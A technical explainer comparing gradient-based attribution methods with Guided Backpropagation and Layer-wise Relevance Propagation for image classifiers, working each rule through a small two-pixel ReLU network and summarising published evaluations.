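# Guided Backpropagation and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation Compared with Gradient-Based Attribution

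## Attribution maps and the gradient methods

Guided Backpropagation (2014) and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP, 2015) are methods for explaining the output of an image classifier, a neural network that sorts pictures into classes such as "gazelle" or "barbell". Both start from the network's score for one class and pass a signal backward through the layers to the pixels. The result is an attribution map, which gives each pixel a number meant to measure how much it mattered to the score. Gradient methods compute their maps from the true derivative of the score. Guided Backpropagation and most forms of LRP replace the derivative with another rule, and researchers disagree about whether this makes the maps better or worse.

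### What a classifier computes

An image enters the network as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a greyscale image and three per pixel for a colour one. VGG-16, an image classifier, takes images of 224 × 224 pixels, or 50,176 pixels in total. Such networks are usually trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes.

The computation runs in layers. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies the numbers from the layer below by its weights, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. Most image classifiers use the ReLU (rectified linear unit) for this:

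$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$$

The ReLU function keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero, so a neuron is active if its sum is positive and outputs zero otherwise. The last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1.

Attribution methods usually explain the logit rather than the probability, because the probability of a class can go up merely through a drop in the scores of the other classes. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave this reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* when synthesising images that score highly for a class.

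Users want an attribution map to show which features mattered, and by how much (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*). But "mattered" has more than one meaning, and methods that build in different meanings give different maps. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would be an identical ordering of the features, 0 no relation). Because the maps can differ this much, readers need to know exactly what each method calculates, and a network with two pixels is enough to work that out.

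### A network with two pixels

Take an image with pixel values $x=(x_1,x_2)$, three hidden neurons, two classes A and B, and no biases:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-x_2),\qquad h_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1+x_2)$$

$$\text{logit A}=2h_1-h_2+h_3,\qquad \text{logit B}=-h_1+2h_2+h_3$$

For the image $x=(2,1)$, the hidden neurons have the values $h_1=3$, $h_2=3$ and $h_3=0$. Logit A is then 6 − 3 + 0 = 3, and logit B is −3 + 6 + 0 = 3. Both classes have the same score on the same image, so any difference between their maps must come from the weights.

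### Gradient

The oldest of the gradient methods is the plain derivative of the logit $S_c$ of class $c$ with respect to each pixel:

$$R_i=\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

Simonyan and colleagues derived the gradient method from the linear case. If the score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would show how important its pixel was. A deep network is not linear, but near a given image the first-order Taylor expansion approximates it with a linear function whose weights are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels. To get a map, they took the absolute value of each derivative and, for colour images, kept the largest of the three values at each pixel.

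One backward pass through the network, called backpropagation, computes all the derivatives at once. It starts at the logit with a signal of 1. The signal is multiplied by the weight of every connection it crosses and, at every ReLU, by 1 if the neuron was active for this image or 0 if it was not. Signals that meet at the same neuron or pixel are added. Guided Backpropagation differs from the gradient only in the step at the ReLU.

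In the small network $h_3$ is off, so only $h_1$ and $h_2$ pass gradients back to the pixels. For logit A, pixel 1 receives 2 · 1 through $h_1$ and −1 · 2 through $h_2$, which sum to 0. Pixel 2 receives 2 · 1 and −1 · (−1), which sum to 3. The gradient for A is therefore (0, 3). The same steps for B give (3, −3).

Taking absolute values changes the map for B to (3, 3), which no longer shows that pixel 2 counts against class B. How much this matters depends on the images. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found absolute values clearer on ImageNet, possibly because the sign there depends on the surroundings. For example, the gradient is negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a white ball on a dark one. On handwritten digits, where the strokes are always white, a positive sign does count in favour of the class.

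### Sensitivity and contribution

A derivative measures sensitivity, which is how a small change to a pixel would affect the score. Someone looking at a map may well want the pixel's contribution instead, which is its share of the current score. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) illustrates the difference with a network that detects cars. Sensitivity concerns what would make the image more or less of a car, while contribution concerns what makes it a car in the first place.

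Gradients and contributions to the output can rank features in opposite orders, even in a model with no hidden layers. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, imagined a formula for a person's capital in ten years' time, $C=1.05\,x_1+10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two investments. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds more to the final capital if it goes into the second investment. But if the person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second contributes $10,000. Both rankings are correct, because the derivatives measure the return on the next dollar while the contributions measure how much of the final capital came from each investment.

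Multiplying each derivative by the value of its pixel turns sensitivity into an estimate of contribution. The method is called Gradient × Input:

$$R_i=x_i\cdot\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) described the product as a first-order approximation of how the output would change if the input went to zero. In the small network it gives (0, 3) for A and (6, −3) for B. Each map adds up to 3, the logit it explains, as it must in a ReLU network without biases. Montavon and colleagues note that such a network satisfies $f(tx)=t\,f(x)$ for any $t\ge 0$, and the products always sum to the output for functions with this property.

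Attributions can sum to the correct total without each one predicting how the logit would change if its pixel were removed. Gradient × Input attributes 6 points of logit B to pixel 1, but setting that pixel to zero changes the hidden neurons to 1, 0 and 1 and lowers logit B by only 3, from 3 to 0. As the pixel decreases, $h_3$ switches on and $h_2$ switches off, and the gradient at the original input does not account for either change.

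Multiplying the derivative by the pixel value also means that a pixel with value 0 scores 0 whatever its derivative. If black is coded as 0, the map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. Smilkov and colleagues raised this objection and also pointed out that the product can look sharp just because the photograph is sharp. An edge in the picture shows up in the map even when the derivatives have no edge there.

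### Integrated Gradients

Derivatives also fail where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave an example with a single input, $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. The function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$, then stays flat. At $x=2$ the derivative is 0, so the only input gets no credit for the change it caused. Gradient × Input also gives 0 there, because it multiplies the input by the derivative. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) makes the same criticism of Gradient × Input.

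Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the derivative over a whole path. It needs a baseline image $x'$ to stand for the absence of content, for which Sundararajan and colleagues suggest plain black, and it follows the straight line from the baseline to the actual image:

$$R_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial S_c\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example above, with a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is 1/2, and 2 × 1/2 gives the input its full attribution of 1. In general, the attributions sum to the score of the image minus the score of the baseline, a property called completeness. A computer approximates the integral with a finite number of steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues report that this takes between 20 and 300 evaluations of the network per image. Black pixels still get an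 attribution of zero when the baseline is black, because the factor $x_i-x'_i$ is zero for them.

With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients returns exactly the Gradient × Input map for the small network. Every image on the path has the form $\alpha x$, and scaling the image by $\alpha$ also scales the three sums inside the ReLUs by $\alpha$. None of the sums changes sign, so the same neurons stay active and the gradient is constant along the path. The average gradient therefore equals the gradient at the image itself, which is the one Gradient × Input uses. The argument holds for any ReLU network without biases and with a zero baseline. It fails for networks with biases because biases do not shrink with the image, and the constants in $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ are what allowed its flat stretch. Most working classifiers have biases, so the two methods generally give different maps for them.

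| Method | Map for logit A | Map for logit B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 3) | (3, −3) |
| Gradient × Input | (0, 3) | (6, −3) |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | (0, 3) | (6, −3) |

### Why the gradient of a deep network looks like noise

On real photographs, the Gradient map is usually disappointing. It tends to be brighter around the object, but it is speckled all over with isolated bright pixels that mean nothing to a human viewer.

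The ReLU is one cause. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient stays constant while the same neurons are active and jumps when a neuron switches on or off. In the small network, the nearest border to $x=(2,1)$ where this happens is the line $x_1=x_2$, about 0.7 away. Crossing it turns on $h_3$ and changes the gradient for A from (0, 3) to (−1, 4). The logit does not jump, because $h_3$ starts from zero. A deep network can have vastly more borders. Samek, Montavon and colleagues observe in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) that, in the worst case, the number of jumps grows exponentially with depth.

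In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) measured the effect in simple networks with one input, one output, random weights and 200 ReLU neurons in each hidden layer. They computed the derivative of the output at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivatives traced a random walk, in which neighbouring inputs have similar values. With 24 layers, they looked like white noise, in which neighbouring values are unrelated.

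Balduzzi and colleagues also proved that in a plain ReLU network the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs is $1/2^L$, where $L$ is the number of layers between the neuron in question and the output. The gradient is a sum over all paths of active neurons through the network. The proof assumes that each input activates half the neurons in a layer and that a quarter are active for both inputs, so every extra layer halves the fraction of one input's active paths that the other input shares. After 24 layers the correlation is about one in 17 million. It falls much more slowly in residual networks, which add connections that skip over layers. With batch normalization (a rescaling of the activations inside the network), the correlation in residual networks falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$. In tests of convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the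 structure in the gradients likewise vanished quickly with depth in the plain networks but was still visible at 50 layers in the residual ones.

This mathematics applies to networks with random weights, before any training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to lessen as a network learns. The evidence for trained classifiers is thinner. Samek and colleagues fed VGG-16 consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell and found that the gradient of the "barbell" output changed much more quickly than the output itself. Smilkov and colleagues changed a photograph gradually, by too little for a human to notice. The classification stayed correct throughout, but the derivatives at one pixel still fluctuated widely relative to the largest derivative in the image. These single illustrations are weak evidence of how severe the problem is in general, but they are consistent with the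 theory.

Noise in the map need not mean that the derivative is wrong. Smilkov and colleagues allow that the scattered pixels might really be central to the network's decision. The more likely trouble, on their account, is that the derivative is correct for a neighbourhood too small to be of interest to anyone. They therefore average it over a larger one. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image $n$ times and takes the mean of the resulting gradients:

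$$R_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial S_c(x+\varepsilon_k)}{\partial x_i},\qquad \varepsilon_k\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

They found that a noise level $\sigma$ of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values worked well, and that the maps hardly changed beyond about 50 samples. They judged this by eye because they had no ground truth. In the small network, noise well below 0.7 seldom crosses a border, so SmoothGrad returns nearly the plain gradient. Larger noise mixes in gradients from the other side of the border.

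Averaging keeps the true derivative but requires more computation. Guided Backpropagation and LRP instead keep the single backward pass and change its rule. Both methods are older than the paper on shattered gradients, so the theorem cannot have been their original motive. Samek and colleagues nonetheless list the noise among the difficulties that practical explanation methods must overcome, and LRP is one of the methods they then present.

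Changing the propagation rule means that the map is no longer the derivative of anything the network computes, so researchers have to check that it still depends on the network in the right way. Two kinds of check have given opposite results. When Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, the Gradient maps changed but the Guided Backpropagation maps hardly did. However, Guided Backpropagation and LRP have beaten the gradient methods in several experiments that remove the highlighted pixels and record how far the score falls.

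## How Guided Backpropagation computes a map

Guided Backpropagation uses the same backward pass that computes the gradient, except that it also discards negative signals at every ReLU. The rule is based on the deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, an older method for finding out what neurons deep inside a classifier respond to.

### The deconvnet

Classifiers such as VGG-16 consist mostly of convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small sets of weights, called filters, across its input, and each filter's outputs at all positions form a grid called a feature map. The first layer's filters work directly on pixels and can be viewed as small images, but deeper filters work on other feature maps and can't be viewed this way. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wanted to find which pattern in an image had caused a given activation in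 the deeper layers.

Their method runs an image through the network, picks one activation, sets all others in its layer to zero and sends the result back down. Three operations undo each layer:

- Unpooling reverses max-pooling, a step that shrinks a feature map by keeping only the largest value in each small window. During the forward pass the deconvnet records where each maximum was (the "switches"), and on the way back it puts the value in that place.
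- Rectification passes the signal through a ReLU. Feature maps never contain negative values in the forward direction, and Zeiler and Fergus wanted their reconstructions to obey the same limit.
- Filtering applies the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally.

Zeiler and Fergus used these pictures to improve an existing ImageNet classifier. Its second-layer reconstructions had artefacts, which they traced to first-layer filters moving four pixels at a time. They reduced the step to two pixels and the filters from 11 × 11 to 7 × 7, and the new network also classified better.

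Simonyan and colleagues noticed that the deconvolutional network method was close to their own gradient method. Both apply the same flipped filters at a convolutional layer and send the signal only to the position of the maximum at a max-pooling layer. They differ only at the ReLU.

### A network without max-pooling

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced Guided Backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), a paper on whether classifiers need max-pooling. They replaced max-pooling with convolutional layers whose filters move two pixels at a time. On CIFAR-10, their best small network had an error of 9.08 per cent, compared with 9.31 per cent for a network of similar size that kept the pooling. They then trained a larger network of this kind on ImageNet and wanted to see what its higher layers had learned.

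The deconvnet worked poorly for this because it relied on max-pooling switches to tie the reconstruction to a particular image. In a network without max-pooling, the reconstruction depends only on the weights and the chosen neuron. The reconstructions still showed clear patterns for the first three layers, but no recognisable structure for higher ones. Springenberg and colleagues explain that neurons in higher layers respond to many different versions of a thing, so no single picture can represent them all, and the reconstruction has to start from a specific image.

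Guided Backpropagation uses the ReLUs to make the map depend on the input image. Ordinary backpropagation already blocks the signal at neurons that were inactive in the forward pass, and this pattern of active neurons can replace the deconvnet's switches as a source of information about the image. Guided Backpropagation keeps that block and also removes negative signals, as the deconvnet does. A negative signal marks a neuron that lowers the activation under study, and the map is meant to show only what raises it.

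### Three rules at the ReLU

Let $z$ be the sum that enters a ReLU in the forward pass, $R$ the signal that reaches the ReLU from above in the backward pass, and $R'$ the signal that continues downward. The symbol $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

$$\text{Gradient:}\qquad R'=\mathbf 1[z>0]\cdot R$$

$$\text{Deconvnet:}\qquad R'=\mathbf 1[R>0]\cdot R$$

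$$\text{Guided Backpropagation:}\qquad R'=\mathbf 1[z>0]\cdot\mathbf 1[R>0]\cdot R$$

In the small network, the signal for logit A reaches the three hidden neurons as their weights in that logit, (2, −1, 1). The gradient drops the 1 because $h_3$ is off for the image (2, 1), leaving (2, −1, 0). The deconvnet drops the −1 because it is negative, leaving (2, 0, 1), so part of its signal passes through $h_3$, which contributed nothing. Guided Backpropagation drops both, leaving (2, 0, 0). All three methods then multiply by the same weights to reach the pixels. Since $h_1$ has a weight of 1 to each pixel, the Guided Backpropagation map for A is (2, 2).

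| Method | Map for logit A | Map for logit B | Cosine between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 3) | (3, −3) | −0.71 |
| Deconvnet | (1, 3) | (3, −1) | 0 |
| Guided Backpropagation | (2, 2) | (4, −2) | 0.32 |

The deconvnet map for A is (1, 3) for every image, because $z$ does not appear in the deconvnet rule and the small network has no max-pooling. Springenberg and colleagues ran into this difficulty with their own network.

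Guided Backpropagation's map depends on the image, but it is not the derivative of the logit. If pixel 1 rises from 2 to 2.1, logit A stays at 3. If pixel 2 rises from 1 to 1.1, logit A rises to 3.3. The gradient (0, 3) matches these changes, while Guided Backpropagation assigns 2 to both pixels. Its map equals the derivative with $h_2$ held fixed at its current value, so that only $h_1$ can change. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledged this, calling the result an "imputed version" of the gradient.

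The values also don't add up to the logit. Both logits are 3, but the map for A sums to 4 and the map for B sums to 2. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel values gives products that sum to 3, but multiplying the Guided Backpropagation maps by them gives (4, 2) for A and (8, −2) for B, which both sum to 6. This is the positive part of each logit. For A, $h_1$ adds 6 and $h_2$ subtracts 3, but the rule discards the subtraction.

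The last column of the table compares the maps for the two classes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for maps that point in the same direction and −1 for maps that point in opposite directions. The gradient maps for A and B largely oppose each other, while the Guided Backpropagation maps are mildly similar. This is because $h_2$ counts against A and in favour of B, and the rule removes half of that contrast by deleting the negative signal. Every signal leaving a hidden ReLU is then zero or positive, so the signals for two classes cannot oppose each other there. Negative values can return to the map only in the last step, from the lowest hidden layer to the pixels. The exact cosines depend on weights chosen for easy arithmetic, so they don't show how similar the maps of a real classifier are.

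### Where the sharpness comes from

Springenberg and colleagues judged their method by eye on a handful of images. They added max-pooling to the trained network so that the deconvnet would have switches, making the comparison fairer. Guided Backpropagation looked equally good with and without the switches, but the deconvnet failed completely without them. Guided Backpropagation also gave cleaner pictures than the deconvnet on a different network that had max-pooling from the start. In *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) compared methods on VGG-16 using two photographs. They also found Guided Backpropagation's maps the sharpest and took this as progress.

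In *Salient deconvolutional networks*, Mahendran and Vedaldi arrived at the same rule, which they called DeSaliNet, and tested which part of it makes the maps sharp. They built eight versions of the backward pass, one for every combination of removing negative signals, blocking signals at inactive neurons and using the switches. Removing negative signals mattered most, and the object's edges appeared only in the versions that did so. Blocking signals at inactive neurons had the second-largest effect, and the switches added little.

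Mahendran and Vedaldi found that sharper maps did not locate objects better. They fed the maps to a program that outlines the foreground object, then scored the outlines on 4,276 ImageNet images by their overlap with the true ones, with 100 a perfect match. With AlexNet, an older classifier, the gradient scored 57.1, Guided Backpropagation 55.6 and the deconvnet 48.3. A fixed blob, the same for every image, scored 46.3. Mahendran and Vedaldi suspect that the program works better with diffuse maps, because a map concentrated on the edges leaves holes in the object. Guided Backpropagation's slightly lower score is therefore weak evidence against it, but the result does not support the idea that sharper maps are more accurate. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) goes further and argues, with a proof, that Guided Backpropagation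 partly recovers the input image.

### Which ReLUs, and which signs

A classifier usually ends in a few fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives input from all neurons in the layer below. These layers also have ReLUs, where users of Guided Backpropagation can apply the modified rule or keep the ordinary derivative. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, tried both on a network that answers questions about rendered scenes. They scored each map from 0 to 1 by how well it picked out the object the question was about. Guided Backpropagation scored about 0.10 higher when they applied the rule at every ReLU than when they applied it only in the convolutional layers.

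For the deconvnet, by contrast, applying its rule everywhere lowered its score by about 0.15, to near zero. A likely reason is that the layers Arras and colleagues list for their network include no max-pooling. With the deconvnet rule at every ReLU, nothing from the forward pass then enters the map, so the map must be the same for every image with the same answer. Applying the rule only in the convolutional layers lets the ordinary derivative carry some information about the image down from the top.

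As with the gradient, users must also decide whether to keep the signs and how to merge the three colour values of each pixel. In the small network, taking absolute values changes the Guided Backpropagation map for B from (4, −2) to (4, 2) and raises its cosine with the map for A from 0.32 to 0.95. For the gradient maps, the cosine rises from −0.71 to 0.71. Setting negative values to zero instead gives cosines of 0.71 for Guided Backpropagation and 0 for the gradient. The measured similarity of two maps therefore depends partly on this step, which has nothing to do with the network. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of merging the values and reported each method's results using the way that suited it best, so their scores are upper estimates of what a user would get without such tuning.

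### Guided Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, show a photograph of a dog and a cat for which Guided Backpropagation produces nearly the same map whether it explains "boxer" or "tiger cat". Their own method, Grad-CAM, separates the two animals but is coarse. It takes the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer and weights each one by the average derivative of the logit over its $Z$ positions:

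$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

In VGG-16 the result $L$ is a grid of only 14 × 14 cells. Guided Grad-CAM enlarges this grid to the size of the image by interpolation and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, with the Guided Backpropagation map. The product is zero wherever Grad-CAM is zero, so the true derivative in the top layers determines which region appears. The fine detail within that region comes from the modified rule.

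To test whether people could tell which class a map explained, Selvaraju and colleagues showed 43 online workers maps of images with two labelled objects and asked which object each map depicted. The workers were right in 61.23 per cent of cases with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44 per cent with Guided Backpropagation, where guessing would have given 50 per cent. The deconvnet reached 53.33 per cent, although the researchers thought its maps less attractive.

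They also compared the maps with the change in the score when patches of the image were covered. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation was 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation, 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.261 for their product, Guided Grad-CAM, so Guided Backpropagation added almost nothing to Grad-CAM on this measure. Arras and colleagues found the reverse in their rendered scenes. Grad-CAM alone was one of the two worst of the ten methods, and they credit the much better score of Guided Grad-CAM mainly to its Guided Backpropagation component. The two tests measure different things, since Grad-CAM's coarse grid can identify the right part of a photograph but spills over the borders of a small object.

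### Activations other than ReLU

The rule relies on the ReLU's output never being negative and its derivative always being 1 or 0. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) uses the non-negative output to restate Guided Backpropagation as a single test, which keeps a signal if its product with the neuron's output is positive. Adding a tiny positive constant to the output turns this test into the deconvnet rule, because the sign of the product then depends only on the signal.

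Many newer networks instead use smooth activations such as GELU, $z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, or SiLU, $z\,\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Both are negative for negative inputs, so a neuron with a negative input is no longer off. *Hierarchical Feature-level Reverse Propagation for Post-Training Neural Networks* (2025) gives the lowest points as −0.170 for GELU, at $z=-0.75$, and −0.278 for SiLU, at $z=-1.28$. At $z=-0.5$ the derivative of GELU is 0.13, so the condition $z>0$ would block a signal that the true gradient lets through.

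GELU's derivative is negative to the left of the function's lowest point, which creates a further ambiguity. At $z=-2$ the derivative is about −0.09. Suppose a signal of 1 arrives there. If the program removes negative signals before multiplying by the derivative, it passes −0.09 downward. If it multiplies first, the product is negative and gets removed, so it passes 0. The order makes no difference with a ReLU, so the original definition does not determine which order is correct for GELU.

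A gate that is never negative can replace the derivative to avoid the sign changes. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) uses $\Phi(z/\tau)$ for GELU and $\sigma(z/\tau)$ for SiLU, where $\tau$ sets how gradually the gate opens. At $z=-2$ and $\tau=1$, the GELU gate is 0.02, so the signal shrinks but keeps its sign. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the gate becomes the ReLU's condition $z>0$. The method keeps negative signals, so it is a soft version of the ReLU's gradient rule, not of Guided Backpropagation. A programmer could also discard the negative signals, and doing so before or after applying the gate would give the same result.

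## How Layer-wise Relevance Propagation computes a map

Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) is designed so that the values in its map add up to the logit. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) treated the logit as a fixed amount of "relevance" and divided it among the neurons of one layer after another until it reached the pixels. The values in a Guided Backpropagation map don't add up to the logit, because that method starts from the derivative and deletes part of it.

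### Conservation

The backward pass begins by giving the chosen logit a relevance equal to its own value and all other logits a relevance of zero. Every neuron then passes its whole relevance down to the neurons that feed it, and a neuron that feeds several others adds up the shares that arrive from them. The total is therefore the same in every layer, a property called conservation:

$$S_c=\sum_k R_k=\sum_j R_j=\dots=\sum_i R_i$$

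Here $k$ runs over the neurons of the last hidden layer, $j$ over those of the layer below, and $i$ over the pixels.

Positive relevance indicates evidence for the class, and negative relevance indicates evidence against it. For example, Bach and colleagues found that the gap at the top of a handwritten 4 had positive relevance for the class "4" and negative relevance for the class "9", because a 9 closes its loop there. Blank pixels could have relevance in this experiment because white pixels had an input value of −1 rather than 0.

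Many different maps can satisfy conservation, including misleading ones. In the small network with two pixels, $h_1$ adds 6 to logit A and $h_2$ subtracts 3, which leaves 3. A rule that divided the 3 in proportion to absolute size would give 2 to $h_1$ and 1 to $h_2$. The total would be right, but $h_2$ would appear as evidence for A even though it lowers the logit. Bach and colleagues make the same point with a linear classifier, and they define LRP as a set of constraints that many different formulas can satisfy. Most of the disagreement about LRP comes from this choice of formula.

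### LRP-0 and LRP-ε

The simplest formula shares relevance in proportion to what each neuron contributed in the forward pass. Let $a_j$ be the output of neuron $j$ (or the value of a pixel), $w_{jk}$ the weight of its connection to neuron $k$ in the next layer, and $b_k$ the bias of neuron $k$. LRP-0 is then

$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{a_jw_{jk}}{z_k}R_k,\qquad z_k=\sum_j a_jw_{jk}+b_k$$

For logit A and the image (2, 1), $h_1$ gets a relevance of 6, $h_2$ gets −3 and $h_3$ gets 0. Pixel 1 contributed 2 of the 3 units in $h_1$ and pixel 2 contributed 1, so they receive 4 and 2 of its relevance. In $h_2$ the contributions were 4 and −1, so its relevance of −3 splits into −4 for pixel 1 and +1 for pixel 2. Adding up each pixel's relevance gives the map (0, 3). Under LRP-0, pixel 2 gets positive relevance from $h_2$ because it reduces the activation of a neuron that lowers logit A.

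The shares can be much larger than the relevance they come from. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 1 and receives contributions of 10 and −9.9. Its sum is only 0.1, so LRP-0 passes on +100 and −99. LRP-ε limits this by adding a small constant to the denominator:

$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{a_jw_{jk}}{z_k+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_k)}R_k$$

With $\varepsilon=1$ the two shares shrink to about 9.1 and −9.0. They add up to 0.09, so most of the neuron's relevance is lost and conservation no longer holds. In the small network, where $h_1$, $h_2$ and the logit all equal 3, the same $\varepsilon$ multiplies the relevance by 3/4 in each of the two layers, so the map for A becomes (0, 1.69).

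Biases also change the total relevance. A bias is part of $z_k$, but no neuron in the layer below receives its share, so neuron $k$ passes on $R_k(1-b_k/z_k)$. If the contributions sum to 2 and the bias is 1, a third of the relevance is lost. If the contributions sum to 4 and the bias is −1, the neuron passes on a third more than it received.

Bach and colleagues compared $\varepsilon=0.01$ with $\varepsilon=100$ on an ImageNet classifier. The smaller value gave more detailed maps that contained more negative relevance. They attribute this to the factor $|z_k|/(|z_k|+\varepsilon)$, by which LRP-ε multiplies the LRP-0 shares. The factor shrinks the shares most for neurons whose sum $z_k$ is close to zero. A sum is often this small because large positive and negative contributions cancel, and these neurons send out much of the negative relevance. They checked this on only a few images and call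 it a qualitative argument.

### Why LRP-0 equals Gradient × Input

Bach and colleagues presented LRP as an alternative to derivatives, and the general scheme does not require the activation function to have one. In a ReLU network, however, LRP-0 returns exactly the Gradient × Input map. Shrikumar and colleagues showed this a year later by cancelling terms between layers, and Ancona and colleagues gave the following proof by induction.

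The claim is that every neuron's relevance equals its output times the derivative of the logit with respect to that output:

$$R_j=a_j\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial a_j}$$

1. The claim holds at the logit, where the relevance is $S_c$ and the derivative of $S_c$ with respect to itself is 1.

2. Suppose it holds for all neurons $k$ in some layer. Putting $R_k=a_k\,\partial S_c/\partial a_k$ into the LRP-0 formula gives, for the layer below,

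$$R_j=a_j\sum_k w_{jk}\,\frac{a_k}{z_k}\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial a_k}$$

3. The output $a_k$ of a ReLU is $z_k$ if the neuron is active and 0 if it is not. The ratio $a_k/z_k$ is therefore 1 or 0, which is also the derivative of the ReLU.

4. The sum is now the chain rule for $\partial S_c/\partial a_j$, so the claim holds for the layer below as well. Repeating the step down to the pixels gives $R_i=x_i\,\partial S_c/\partial x_i$.

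The argument still holds with max-pooling, because both methods send everything to the position of the maximum. It also holds with biases, as long as $z_k$ includes them.

Ancona and colleagues extend the result to other activation functions $f$. When $\varepsilon$ is negligible, LRP-ε always equals the input times a modified derivative, in which the ratio $f(z)/z$ replaces the slope $f'(z)$. For tanh, the ratio is the average slope between 0 and $z$, which is a reasonable substitute. The sigmoid equals 1/2 at zero, so its ratio grows without bound as $z$ approaches zero. At $z=0.01$ the ratio is about 50, while the true slope is about 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP-ε failed to give meaningful maps with the sigmoid. For GELU, the ratio is $\Phi(z)$, the non-negative gate that some newer methods use in place of GELU's derivative.

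Given this equivalence, *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) recommends computing LRP-0 as Gradient × Input, which involves no division and so needs no stabilizer. LRP-ε differs from Gradient × Input when $\varepsilon$ is not negligible. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) rewrites LRP-ε as ordinary backpropagation in which an active ReLU multiplies the signal by $z/(z+\varepsilon)$ instead of 1. It reports that LRP-ε maps were more useful in training than the noisy LRP-0 maps.

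### Rules that favour positive contributions

Bach and colleagues also proposed a rule that treats positive and negative contributions separately. Writing $(\cdot)^+$ for the positive part of a number and $(\cdot)^-$ for the negative part, LRP-αβ is

$$R_j=\sum_k\left(\alpha\,\frac{(a_jw_{jk})^+}{\sum_{j'}(a_{j'}w_{j'k})^+}-\beta\,\frac{(a_jw_{jk})^-}{\sum_{j'}(a_{j'}w_{j'k})^-}\right)R_k,\qquad \alpha-\beta=1$$

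Some papers, including the original, write $\alpha+\beta=1$ and make $\beta$ negative, so their $\alpha=2,\ \beta=-1$ is the same setting as LRP-α2β1 here. With this setting, a neuron passes twice its relevance to its positive contributors and minus its relevance to its negative ones, however large the contributions were. In $h_2$, the contributions of 4 and −1 get 2 and −1 times the neuron's relevance, compared with 4/3 and −1/3 under LRP-0. The denominators can no longer come close to zero through cancellation.

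The LRP-α2β1 formula needs contributions of both signs. Since $h_1$ has only positive ones, it would pass on twice the relevance it received unless the program treats this case separately. Montavon and colleagues report that α2β1 worked well on CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet, but that α1β0 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet.

With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, the negative contributions drop out altogether. What remains is the z+ rule:

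$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{(a_jw_{jk})^+}{\sum_{j'}(a_{j'}w_{j'k})^+}R_k$$

For logit A, $h_1$ is the only positive contributor, so it receives the full relevance of 3 and splits it between the pixels as (2, 1). For logit B, $h_2$ receives all the relevance and passes it to pixel 1, which gives a map of (3, 0). The z+ rule is stricter than Guided Backpropagation because it removes each negative contribution separately, whereas Guided Backpropagation first sums the signals that meet at a neuron and then removes the total if it is negative.

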